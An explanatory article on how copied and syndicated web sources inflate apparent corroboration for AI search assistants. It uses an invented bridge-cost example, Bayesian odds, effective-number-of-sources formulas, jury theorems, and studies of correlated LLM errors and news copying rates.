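# Why agreement among copied web sources can mislead AI systems

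## Why AI systems treat agreement among web pages as evidence

A search assistant is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes an answer, usually with links to the pages it used. When several pages make the same claim, the assistant often treats it as more credible than if it appeared on only one page. People do the same, and for most purposes they are right to. The inference fails when all the pages took the claim from one source, because a mistake in that source then appears on every page.

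In an invented example, a town opens a bridge that cost 84 million euros. A reporter for a news agency, which sells its stories to other publishers, swaps two digits in her notes and reports 48 million. Two newspapers print the agency's story word for word. A broadcaster cuts it to four paragraphs for its website, losing the agency's name. An engineering magazine retells it in new words, and a travel site condenses the magazine's version. Someone then asks a search assistant what the bridge cost, and the assistant answers 48 million and links to all five pages. The links work, and every page supports the wrong figure.

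Each of the five pages is a report, meaning a page or article that states a given claim. Their shared origin is the wire story, though an origin can also be an observation or a document. The newspapers and the broadcaster published copies, which repeat an earlier report verbatim or with light editing. The magazine and the travel site published rewrites, which present the same content in new wording. Any two of the five pages have source dependence, meaning that either one derives from the other or both derive from the same origin. The broadcaster also damaged the story's provenance, which is the record of where information came from and the steps it passed through.

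A sixth page could come from a reporter for the town's weekly paper who reads the construction contract at the town hall and writes 84 million. Her report and the wire story are independent because their authors gathered their information separately. If she had also reported 48 million, her report would have corroborated the agency's figure, meaning that it would have given the figure independent support. The other five pages don't corroborate it, however many readers they have.

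### From question to answer

Most search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches text from outside the model and adds it to the model's input before the model writes anything. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes this as combining what the model absorbed in training with knowledge that it looks up.

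The model first turns the user's question into search terms, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for search assistants, gave ordinary language models two tools. One returned titles, addresses and snippets, which are short extracts from each page. The other fetched the full text of any page the model chose to open. If the model doesn't open a page, it has only the snippet to go on. In the bridge case, the model could see five extracts containing "48 million" and no agency credit, since a credit usually appears at the top or foot of an article.

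Many assistants search several times. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes down what information it still lacks, issues a query and receives passages, which stay in its context (the text it can see) for the next turn. The model stops when it judges that it has enough information, which it may well do after finding the same figure on five pages.

The system has to turn pages into claims. An ordinary assistant does this as it reads, but checking systems often make it a separate step. The fact-checker that Han and colleagues built to grade answers, for example, splits a text into claims that each hold one verifiable fact, with names and dates filled in so that each claim makes sense on its own. When it turns a claim into a search query, it is instructed to drop phrases such as "according to reliable sources" as redundant. That is sensible for searching, but this kind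 of extraction tends to reduce five articles to five identical statements about a bridge, losing the hints some articles gave about where the number came from. The model then writes the answer and attaches the links.

### Where agreement enters

Designers sometimes make agreement among pages an explicit rule. A crude rule, such as "accept the claim if three pages agree", only counts web addresses. Han and colleagues' fact-checker uses a more careful one. Its prompt instructs the model to mark a claim true only if two or more independent web pages support it, and false only if two or more contradict it. If the model cannot find two, one page from an official or authoritative body is enough.

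The prompt includes the word "independent" but does not define it or give a way to test for it, and the step that issues the verdict uses each page's title, link, date and a preliminary analysis of its content. The five bridge pages would probably pass as independent. The prompt also requires the model to discard the most authoritative site's view when several somewhat less authoritative sites contradict it. If enough respectable outlets had bought one agency's story, following this rule exactly would mean rejecting the town's own accounts in favour of that agency's typing error.

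Search engines have also used agreement as evidence. Google announced in August 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable, that its systems could recognise consensus, which it defined as several high-quality web sources agreeing on a fact. It used this to check the highlighted answer above some search results, and the check worked even when the sources used different words. Google's description covers the quality of the sources but not where each one got the fact, so a good newspaper's rewrite of a wire story would seem to count as a second source.

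Some designers try to account for sources that depend on one another. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system for checking technical claims, rates each source's independence as high, medium or low and uses that rating to weight the source in a consensus score. The score's accuracy therefore depends on whether the ratings are right.

Xie and Ni's system corrects news summaries using evidence from three channels: the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the lead sections of three Wikipedia articles, and five web snippets. Two language models each read all the evidence together and score from 0 to 1 how strongly it contradicts a claim. The system revises claims whose average score exceeds 0.5. Xie and Ni appeal to the journalistic practice of corroboration, but the channels may not be independent, because a Wikipedia article and a web snippet can both come from the story being summarized. It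 is hard to judge from their test how much the agreement was worth, because the average factuality score on 100 summaries rose only from 81 to 82, and they did not vary whether the sources depended on one another.

Agreement can also affect an answer when no rule favors it. If all five passages in a model's context give a figure of 48 million, each one pushes the model toward writing that figure. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that two of the four models they tested accepted far more false claims after three identical reprints than after a single report. A later section covers this experiment in detail.

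Training does not necessarily remove the habit. Developers commonly reward a search assistant for a correct final answer, or for citations that support what it wrote, and an answer with five links that trace back to one origin can earn full reward on both measures. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed the service's own check for correctness. In 85 of them, a third, the assistant cited several addresses that led back to too few separate origins to count as independent support. The figure describes only one service, but a reader who judged support by the number of links would often have overestimated it.

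### Why agreement deserves some trust

Agreement is useful evidence because separate observers rarely make the same mistake. The bridge has one correct cost and an enormous number of possible incorrect ones. If the agency's reporter swaps two digits and writes 48 million, a second reporter who reads the contract herself is very unlikely to make the same error. So when two people who worked separately report the same number, the most likely explanation is that both got it right. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) relies on the same intuition that independent sources seldom provide the same false values.

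The argument holds only if sources make their errors independently. A newspaper that reprints the wire story will print 48 million whether that figure is right or wrong, so its agreement with the agency adds no evidence about the bridge. There must also be many possible wrong answers, because two mistaken sources always agree on a yes-or-no question, even if they worked independently.

Berti-Equille and colleagues give a small example of how copying can distort a majority vote. Three databases independently list the employers of five researchers, and only the first is right about all of them. A majority vote among the three gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. The example then adds two copies of the third database, the least accurate of the three. One copy is exact and the other has a single change. The copies add no new information about where anyone worked, but the third database's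 answer now wins the vote for every researcher, and it is wrong for three of the five. For one of those three, the correct employer had two of three votes before the copies were added and two of five afterwards.

To judge whether pages are independent, Zhao and colleagues ask where each page's support for the claim ultimately comes from. Reposts of one press release share an origin, as do several queries to one dataset. A paraphrase without new fact-gathering adds no new origin, and neither does an article that sums up what "multiple outlets" have reported. Separate interviews or measurements count as independent, as do separate first-hand reports of the same event.

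That last provision is right only if independence is judged separately for each claim. Suppose that the mayor misspoke at the opening and two newspaper reporters in the audience both wrote down that the bridge cost 48 million. They are independent witnesses to what the mayor said, but their figure for the cost has a single origin, the mayor. The same two newspapers can therefore be independent sources for one sentence in an article and not for the next.

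### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Metales and colleagues distinguish four questions that discussions of copying often conflate: whether two texts are similar, whether one report depends on another or on the same origin, whether the authors gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. Answering one of these questions does not settle any of the others.

| Properties | An example where they come apart |
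|---|---|
| Similar text and source dependence | Two booksellers list the same title, author and year because both are right, and neither copied the other. The magazine's rewrite shares hardly a sentence with the wire story and depends on it completely. |
| Similar text and independent gathering | Two reporters sit in one courtroom and print the judge's ruling word for word. |
| Similar text and truth | The newspaper's reprint matches the wire story perfectly, and its figure is wrong. |
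| Source dependence and independent gathering | Two bloggers each guess that the bridge cost 50 million. They have no common origin, yet neither gathered any information. |
| Source dependence and truth | If the agency had filed 84 million, the five pages would be just as dependent and all of them correct. |
| Independent gathering and truth | Two reporters separately see barriers across the bridge and each write that the town has postponed the opening. The barriers were there for the ribbon-cutting. |

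The distinctions matter in practice because software can check only the earlier items on the list. Metales and colleagues state that their detectors measure textual similarity and estimate dependence, and that their paper does not establish whether sources gathered their information separately or whether their claims are true. Such detectors miss collusion. If several outlets coordinate on a false claim and each writes its own article, a comparison of the texts may find no copying.

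### Circular reporting and the two-source rule

Circular reporting occurs when a claim seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. The bridge case is an example, although its sources don't form a circle. A literal circle would form if someone added the 48 million figure to an online encyclopedia without a source, a newspaper printed it from there, and an encyclopedia editor then cited the newspaper. Anyone who followed the citation would find a reputable newspaper. This can happen without bad faith, though people have also done it on purpose.

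Journalists have long guarded against this problem by having at least two trustworthy sources verify everything. Index on Censorship (2016) calls this the "two-sources rule" in a list of tips for reporters. As Metales and colleagues point out, the rule counts independent sources, not publications. The five bridge pages therefore count as one source.

Newsrooms have never applied the two-source rule by simply counting sources. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, internal guidance for its journalists, makes two independent sources the basic rule and then lists exceptions. One BBC correspondent is generally enough, and so is the Associated Press on a White House statement. The BBC's *Breaking News* (2009) lets the UK desk sometimes run a story on the word of the Press Association, Britain's national news agency, but advises caution about details such as a death toll until staff have confirmed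 them. A source qualifies for an exception when there is reason to think it is in a position to know.

The earlier guidance also covers a case almost identical to the bridge problem. BBC staff should avoid running a story that the Press Association appears to have taken from a local newspaper unless they can confirm the facts or get further quotes, because publication by the BBC "gives it added credibility". The agency's version is a second publication of the newspaper's story and the BBC's would be a third, but all three would have the same source.

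The central question in verification is "How do you know that?", according to *Verification Fundamentals*, a handbook chapter for reporters and emergency workers. A reporter can call the agency and ask, but a search assistant normally has only the pages. In the bridge case, the broadcaster had already removed the sentence that answered the question.

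## Calculating what agreeing sources are worth

A short calculation shows how far wrong a search assistant goes when it counts one story five times. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim that is 80% likely to be true has odds of 4 to 1, and one that could equally well go either way has even odds, 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is simplest in this form:

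odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

### Five reports, or one report five times

Suppose a reader who knows nothing about a new bridge starts from even odds that it will charge a toll. Every reporter gets questions like this right 80% of the time, so a reporter writes that there will be a toll with probability 0.8 if there will be one and 0.2 if there won't. One report of a toll therefore multiplies the reader's odds by 0.8/0.2, which is 4.

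If five reporters gather their information separately and all report a toll, the reader multiplies by 4 five times and gets odds of 1,024 to 1. Suppose instead one reporter wrote the story and four websites copied it. The first report still multiplies the odds by 4. Each copy would mention a toll whether or not the town had planned one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader who treats the five pages as independent reports thinks the risk of error is about one in a thousand when it is one in five.

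The starting odds matter too. If tolls are so rare in the region that the reader begins at 100 to 1 against, five independent reports bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favor, but one report and four copies of it leave them at 25 to 1 against.

Copies can also reverse the answer. If three pages copied from one origin deny the toll and two independent reports affirm it, naive counting gives three factors of 4 for "false" and two for "true", so the claim comes out false at 4 to 1. Correct counting gives one factor for "false" and two for "true", so the claim comes out true, also at 4 to 1. Among equally reliable independent sources, only the margin counts, so two copies mistaken for independent sources can reverse a narrow result. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives a formula for such votes in which a result of 105 to 100 is worth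 as much as 5 to 0.

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence for a figure, such as the bridge's cost, than for a yes-or-no claim. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) assume one true value and n false ones, with a mistaken source equally likely to give any of the false ones. A report from a source that is right with probability A then favors its figure over any single rival by a factor of nA/(1 − A), which is 400 if there are 100 false figures and sources are right 80% of the time. After one report of 48 million, the odds that the figure is right are again 4 to 1, because it has 100 rivals. A second independent report of the same figure raises the odds to 1,600 to 1, whereas a second independent report of a toll would raise them only to 16 to 1.

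Copying therefore does more damage when the claim is a precise number. An assistant that treated all five bridge pages as independent reports would calculate odds of about 100 billion to 1 that the agency's figure, with its swapped digits, is correct, when the odds should still be 4 to 1. Even for independent reporters, a factor of 400 is probably too high, because real mistakes cluster. For example, two people who both find the original budget instead of the final bill will report the same wrong cost without having read each other.

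### When the second outlet checked the story

A copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 only if the second outlet would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Some newsrooms don't meet this condition because they check an agency's story before running it, for example by calling the town hall. Dong and colleagues likewise warn against ignoring everything a copier provides, since copiers may verify some of what they copy.

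Bayes' rule can account for an outlet's checking without any change. The likelihood ratio of a reprint is the probability that the outlet prints the story if it is true, divided by the probability that it prints the story if it is false. Suppose a newspaper checks every agency story, and its check passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Its reprint multiplies the odds that the story is true by 3. The agency's report of a toll and the checked reprint together give odds of 12 to 1, close to the 16 to 1 from two independent reports.

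Usually, though, the reader doesn't know whether a newspaper checked the story. If only one newspaper in five makes such a check and the others print whatever arrives, a reprint appears with probability 0.98 when the story is true and 0.86 when it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.14, which raises the odds that the story is true from 4 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1. A reprint that might have been checked therefore adds very little evidence, so it helps to find out whether a check took place.

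The check also has to use evidence that doesn't come from the story's origin. A newspaper that calls the agency to confirm the agency's own figure, or finds the figure on another site that carries the same story, will pass a false story as readily as a true one. Five newspapers that all call the same press officer have together made only one check. Search results also leave out the newspapers that rejected the story. If fifty newspapers receive a false story and each applies a check that lets through 30% of false stories, about fifteen still print it, which is enough to fill a page of results, and the 35 that dropped it don't appear. An assistant that sees five reprints might well have seen five whether the story was true or false, so it can't multiply by 3 for each one.

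### Estimates with correlated errors

Checked reprints, like many other sources, fall between independent reports and exact copies. For numerical estimates, a formula covers these intermediate cases. Suppose k people estimate the size of the crowd at the bridge's opening, and some of them worked from the same aerial photograph. Their errors are then correlated. The correlation, written ρ (rho), is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when all the errors are the same.

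Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of sources. For k estimates whose errors all have the same correlation with one another, Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, write out the result as

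effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. For an unbiased estimate, variance is the average squared error. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. The average of k estimates with correlation ρ has variance v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, which is larger than v/k because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent estimates. For example, five estimates with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent ones.

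| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

As the number of estimates, k, grows, the number of independent estimates they are worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, so no number of estimates can be worth four independent ones. Clemen and Winkler described such limits as "remarkably low".

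*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) divides the error in reports that share an origin into the origin's own error and the error each reader adds when extracting the figure from it. The correlation ρ is the origin's share of the total error variance. Averaging over more readers reduces the readers' errors but not the origin's. If everyone copies perfectly, ρ is 1 and any number of reports is worth only as much as one. If readers make errors, a second reading of the same document adds some information, so a system that discards every report after the first loses a little.

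Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, all have the same variance, and every pair is equally correlated. Web reports seldom meet these conditions. For example, four exact copies of one estimate plus one independent estimate form ten pairs. Six pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.6. With that average, the formula gives an effective number of 1.5, but the right answer is 2. A plain average of all five estimates is worth only 1.5 because it counts the copied estimate four times. It is better to calculate what each origin's reports are worth and then add those values, as Bara does.

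The calculation also requires knowing ρ, which is often the hard part. Broomell and Budescu collect some measurements for human experts. The average correlation was 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. At that correlation, thirteen forecasters would be worth 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. These figures are only a rough guide to the correlation between errors, because they measure the correlation between forecasts, which also move together when everyone is right.

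### Why yes-or-no reports need a different calculation

The formula for estimates with normal errors doesn't apply unchanged to yes-or-no reports. When errors are normal, a set of estimates carries the same amount of information whatever the estimates turn out to be, but the value of a set of yes-or-no reports depends on whether they agree.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a small model in which they could compute the exact answer. A source judges a yes-or-no question and is right with some fixed probability. Three reports pass on the source's judgment, and each has some chance of reversing it. Shao and colleagues set the two probabilities so that any single report is right 65% of the time, and varied only the dependence, which they define as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is. At zero dependence,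 the source is always right and every error comes from a report reversing its judgment. At full dependence, the reports are perfect copies of a source that is right 65% of the time.

In this model, one report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and two independent reports multiply them by 1.86 twice. The table gives the value of three agreeing reports as an equivalent number of independent reports, so "1.70 reports" means that the three together multiply the odds by 1.86 to the power of 1.70.

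| Dependence | Source is right | Each report garbles it | Three agreeing reports are worth | Odds, starting from even | Value from the normal-error formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 | 6.4 to 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.00 |

After the first report, most of the added evidence comes from the second. At a dependence of 0.3, the second adds 0.53 of a report and the third adds 0.18. At 0.6, they add 0.24 and 0.03. Some designers instruct their models to count each source once, which is therefore exactly right for perfect copies but somewhat too strict for imperfect ones.

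The normal-error formula is accurate when reports are fully independent or fully dependent, but it overstates the evidence in between. The gap is small with three reports and widens as reports accumulate. At a dependence of 0.3, unlimited agreeing reports would establish the source's view with certainty, but the source is right only 75% of the time. That gives odds of 3 to 1, equivalent to about 1.8 independent reports, while the formula's limit is 3.3 reports.

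If two of the three reports are yes and one is no, the set is worth exactly one report at every level of dependence below 1, because a yes and a no from the same source cancel and leave a single yes. Dependence therefore lowers the value of the three reports only when they all agree, and no formula that uses only the number of reports and their correlation can reproduce that.

### Juries that see the same evidence

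According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if jurors err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

Dietrich and List argue that real juries don't meet the independence condition. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and a larger jury only adds more people who have seen it. Or suppose an observer who knows the defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors all voted "not guilty". The observer would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and would expect the eleventh juror to vote wrongly too. If the jurors erred independently, the first ten votes would give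 no reason to expect that.

In their model, the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes. Each juror has a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority matches the ideal reading approaches certainty, but the chance that the verdict is true approaches only the probability that the evidence points the right way. Earlier models, in which some jurors followed opinion leaders, had mostly kept certainty as the limit and made the jury slower to reach it, whereas shared evidence lowers the limit.

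A few unanimous votes are enough to come close to the limit. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One vote of "guilty" raises the odds to 2.8 to 1, and five unanimous votes raise them to 8.9 to 1. No jury of any size can push them past 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, so even a unanimous jury could not satisfy a court that requires 95% to convict. If the five jurors were instead independent witnesses to the crime, each right 80% of the time, their agreement would give odds of 1,024 to 1.

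### Many agents reading one page

A designer can set up such a jury without meaning to. Many research systems now split a question among agents, which are instances of a language model that each search, read and report back. If the search engine ranks the wire story first, ten agents may open it and file ten reports that the bridge cost 48 million. One agent may also read another's summary. Bara points out that the system has then created the dependence itself and may wrongly count the resulting agreement as corroboration.

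Bara measured how much this distorts a system's confidence. A small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of 300 fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. The memo's total differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, as a real document's might. The experiment collected up to 32 separate reports on the same memo and combined them into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

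With one report, the interval contained the truth in 94.0% of cases. With 32 reports treated as independent, it did so in only 26.3%. The intervals had shrunk as if 32 people had inspected the company's books, although the estimates were no worse. With 32 reports, the typical error was five and a half times the method's stated uncertainty. Bara also kept the number of reports at 16 and raised the number of separate memos behind them from 1 to 16. The same naive method's intervals then contained the truth in 92.7% of cases, up from 40.0%, so the problem came from the reports' shared origin rather than their number.

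A method that allowed for the shared memo did much better, with intervals that contained the truth in 85% to 94% of cases. It still fell short because it assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. When the model misread a memo once, it tended to misread it the same way again, and the correlation between its errors was 0.72. Averaging 32 readings reduced the error variance by less than a fifth. The effective number of reports was about 1.2, compared with about 2.9 if the errors had been independent. Once Bara included the correlation, the intervals contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. He made this change after seeing the simpler method's results, though he estimated the correlation from separate companies.

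These results come from one small model doing arithmetic on artificial memos, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere. A stronger model that rarely misreads a page would gain even less from reading it again, because nearly all the remaining errors would come from the page itself. The underlying limit applies to any model, because reports produced only from a document can't contain more information about the world than the document does. Bara also proves that a system can't in general tell from the content of reports whether they share an origin, so it has to keep track of what each agent read.

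Extra agents reading the same source can sometimes help. One may notice an amendment on page 40 of a contract that the others missed, or know something relevant from its training, which acts as a further source. But to establish what the bridge cost, one agent that finds the construction contract is worth more than any number of agents that reread the wire story.

### Different models, similar mistakes

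Evidence suggests that using different models for the agents helps less than a designer would hope, even though models from different companies might misread a page in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

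Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed, so better models may not fix the problem. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

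Random guessing is a weak baseline, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people who fall for them would also agree with one another. The questions also tested what models know, not how they read web pages, so 60% can't serve as the ρ in the effective-number formula, but it does allow a rough calculation of what agreement between two models is worth. Suppose each gets 80% of four-option questions right. If they erred independently and chose wrong options at random, the odds that an answer they agreed on was right would be 48 to 1. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, the odds would be 27 to 1. If they also tended to miss the same questions, so that the second model missed half of those the first missed, the odds would fall to 12 to 1.

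The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

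## Recognising how one claim reaches many pages

The calculations so far require knowing which reports share an origin. On the web, a reader or an AI system has to work that out, and the clues depend on how the claim spread.

### Routes and their traces

A news agency's client may print a story whole, shorten it or build its own article around it. The usual signs of agency copy are long stretches of identical text and the agency's name, either beside the reporter's or in the opening line that gives the place of reporting. Clients often remove the name. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) compared 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers with the agencies' output. The newspapers credited an agency for only 1% of the items, although 30% repeated agency copy almost word for word. The *Daily Mail* printed some agency stories verbatim under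 the byline "Daily Mail Reporter".

An agency's name may not lead to the origin either, because agencies take material from one another. The Slovenian Press Agency has few correspondents abroad and relies on exchange agreements with foreign agencies. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, compared the Slovenian agency's English articles with reports from 15 of those agencies, matching sentences by meaning. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other. In the rest, one sentence in either text shared content with several in the other. The openings of the Slovenian articles were more often original than the middles and ends, so a search extract showing only the first lines could make a derived article look like original reporting.

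Newspapers with the same owner share articles, and ownership records are the best way to trace this. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) found that sites with the same owner choose much more similar news than sites with different owners. That similarity alone doesn't prove copying, but the paper also cites a study by Garz and Ots of 108 Swedish newspapers, in which those that changed owners ran less local news and more content from other newspapers in their new group. Ownership records need frequent updating, since *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) found that acquired outlets' coverage becomes more like their new owner's within months.

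Syndication is the licensed reuse of material from other suppliers, such as a columnist or a public-radio network. The copies are mostly verbatim and usually keep the writer's name, so the same byline at several outlets that don't employ the writer is a useful sign of syndication.

A shared press release is harder to recognise, because two newsrooms can each rewrite it without looking at the other's work, and their articles may have only the quotations in common. The company or ministry has often left the release on its own website, where it can be compared with the articles. Lewis and colleagues found a story in *The Times* about a medal for an Iraq veteran that repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost verbatim. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a companion report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, adds that such material often reaches newspapers through agency copy,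 which many journalists regard as authoritative. Some journalists then consult both the release and the agency's version, and may feel they have two sources. Skilled publicists leave less evidence. One told the researchers that he no longer relied on releases and instead placed interviews with a few chosen outlets.

Aggregators, which republish or summarise other sites' articles, usually link to the page they used, so copying through them is the easiest kind to trace. The linked page may itself be a copy, though.

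An online encyclopedia can end up citing a copy of its own claim as the source. Dates can reveal this on Wikipedia, which keeps every version of an article and the time of each edit. In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote there that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned the claim, an editor cited an article in *The Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, but that article was published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman later denied the story on television.

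Language models have made rewriting nearly effortless. Metales and colleagues had three models each reword 200 news articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their text comparison recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of these rewrites. The content survives rewriting, especially the names and figures.

It isn't known how many published articles are AI rewrites, but a good deal of news now involves AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran an AI-text detector on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed using AI. A flagged article may still contain original reporting, since a reporter can have a model write up her own notes.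 But flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims, and an invented detail in a rewrite can look like a second reporter's finding.

Campaigns that plant one message on many sites may use any of these methods. *Infini-News* (2026), a search tool for 1.3 billion archived news articles, treats identical text published simultaneously by several outlets as a marker of coordinated manipulation. The same search also finds ordinary syndication, so a match shows that the pages share a text but not why. Shared ownership can be another clue. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used an algorithm that infers connections between websites from the stories they spread. One cluster held 338 sites with innocuous local names, all owned by one company, Metric Media. Separately owned sites that collude but each write their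 own article may leave none of these traces.

### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues measured how common near-copies are. They drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a public archive of news pages, covering 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. Their software linked two articles from different outlets when enough of the five-word sequences in their first 2,000 characters matched. It linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet.

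These articles formed 12,243 copy groups. Of these, 7,550 had two outlets, 3,858 had three to five, and 670 had six to ten. Only 165 had more than ten, with a maximum of 50, but any of these could fill a page of search results by itself.

The researchers then labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the route that connected them:

| Route | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency copy | 52 |
| Titles with the same owner | 40 |
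| Syndication | 22 |
| Press release | 8 |
| Aggregator | 1 |
| None (the software made an error) | 27 |

In the 27 errors, the pages shared only standard text such as login notices. Of the 123 genuine pairs, 71 did not come from an agency, so a system that looked only for agency stories would have missed more than half. Press releases are probably more common than the table indicates, because comparing wording misses outlets that rewrite a release.

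An AI assistant that could see the software's similarity scores drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, 70 linked and 30 unlinked, without seeing the drafts. They agreed on whether the two articles were dependent in every pair, but chose the same exact label for only 84. Nearly half of their disagreements were between agency copy and shared ownership, which can both apply to the same pair. The counts are therefore good evidence that most links were real, but they show only roughly how common each route was.

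The 18.9% is a lower bound for near-copies because the sample held only about 28% of the archive. If an article had one copy in the archive, there was a 28% chance that the sample included it. With five copies, the chance that it included at least one rises to about 81%, so the sample missed small groups most often. False links made by the software inflate the figure, but the effect seems small. After the researchers deleted lines that recurred in 20 or more articles, 97% of the labelled pairs that remained linked were genuine, and the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%.

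The articles also predate ChatGPT. Publishers who once pasted a story can now have a model reword it, so comparing wording would probably catch a smaller share of dependent articles today. A repeat of the study could find less copying even if dependence had grown.

Other studies have examined different kinds of repetition. *Southern Newswires* (2025) identified agency stories in old newspapers from the American South. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) measured verbatim copying among French news sites. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) counted how many publishers carried each fact or comment that AI answers cited.

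| Study | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Southern Newswires* | Southern US newspapers, early 1960s | Articles from news agencies | 15–18% |
| Lewis and colleagues | Five UK newspapers, two weeks in 2006 | Items wholly or mainly from agency copy | 49% |
| Cagé and colleagues | French online news, 2013 | Text not copied from earlier articles | 32.6% |
| Metales and colleagues | English-language news sites, 2017–2019 | Articles with a near-copy at another outlet | 18.9% |
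| Kuntur and colleagues | Slovenian Press Agency, 2023 and 2025 | Articles with a sentence matching an earlier foreign report | 37% |
| Mobius and colleagues | News of the US–Iran war, June 2026 | Publishers carrying each cited fact or comment | 22.4 on average |

The results can't be read as a trend. The French figure implies that each piece of original text appeared about three times, which seems like far more copying than Metales and colleagues found. Much of the difference is probably due to the unit of measurement. French sites that copied an article took only 9.4% of its text on average, and software that compares whole articles would not detect most of this copying. Even the French count does not include reworded text.

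The Slovenian figure is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 52%, but only 387 of the 1,037 articles, or 37%, still had a match after the researchers removed cases in which the foreign report came later. Some of those matches may be separate accounts of the same event, because the method matches articles with similar meanings.

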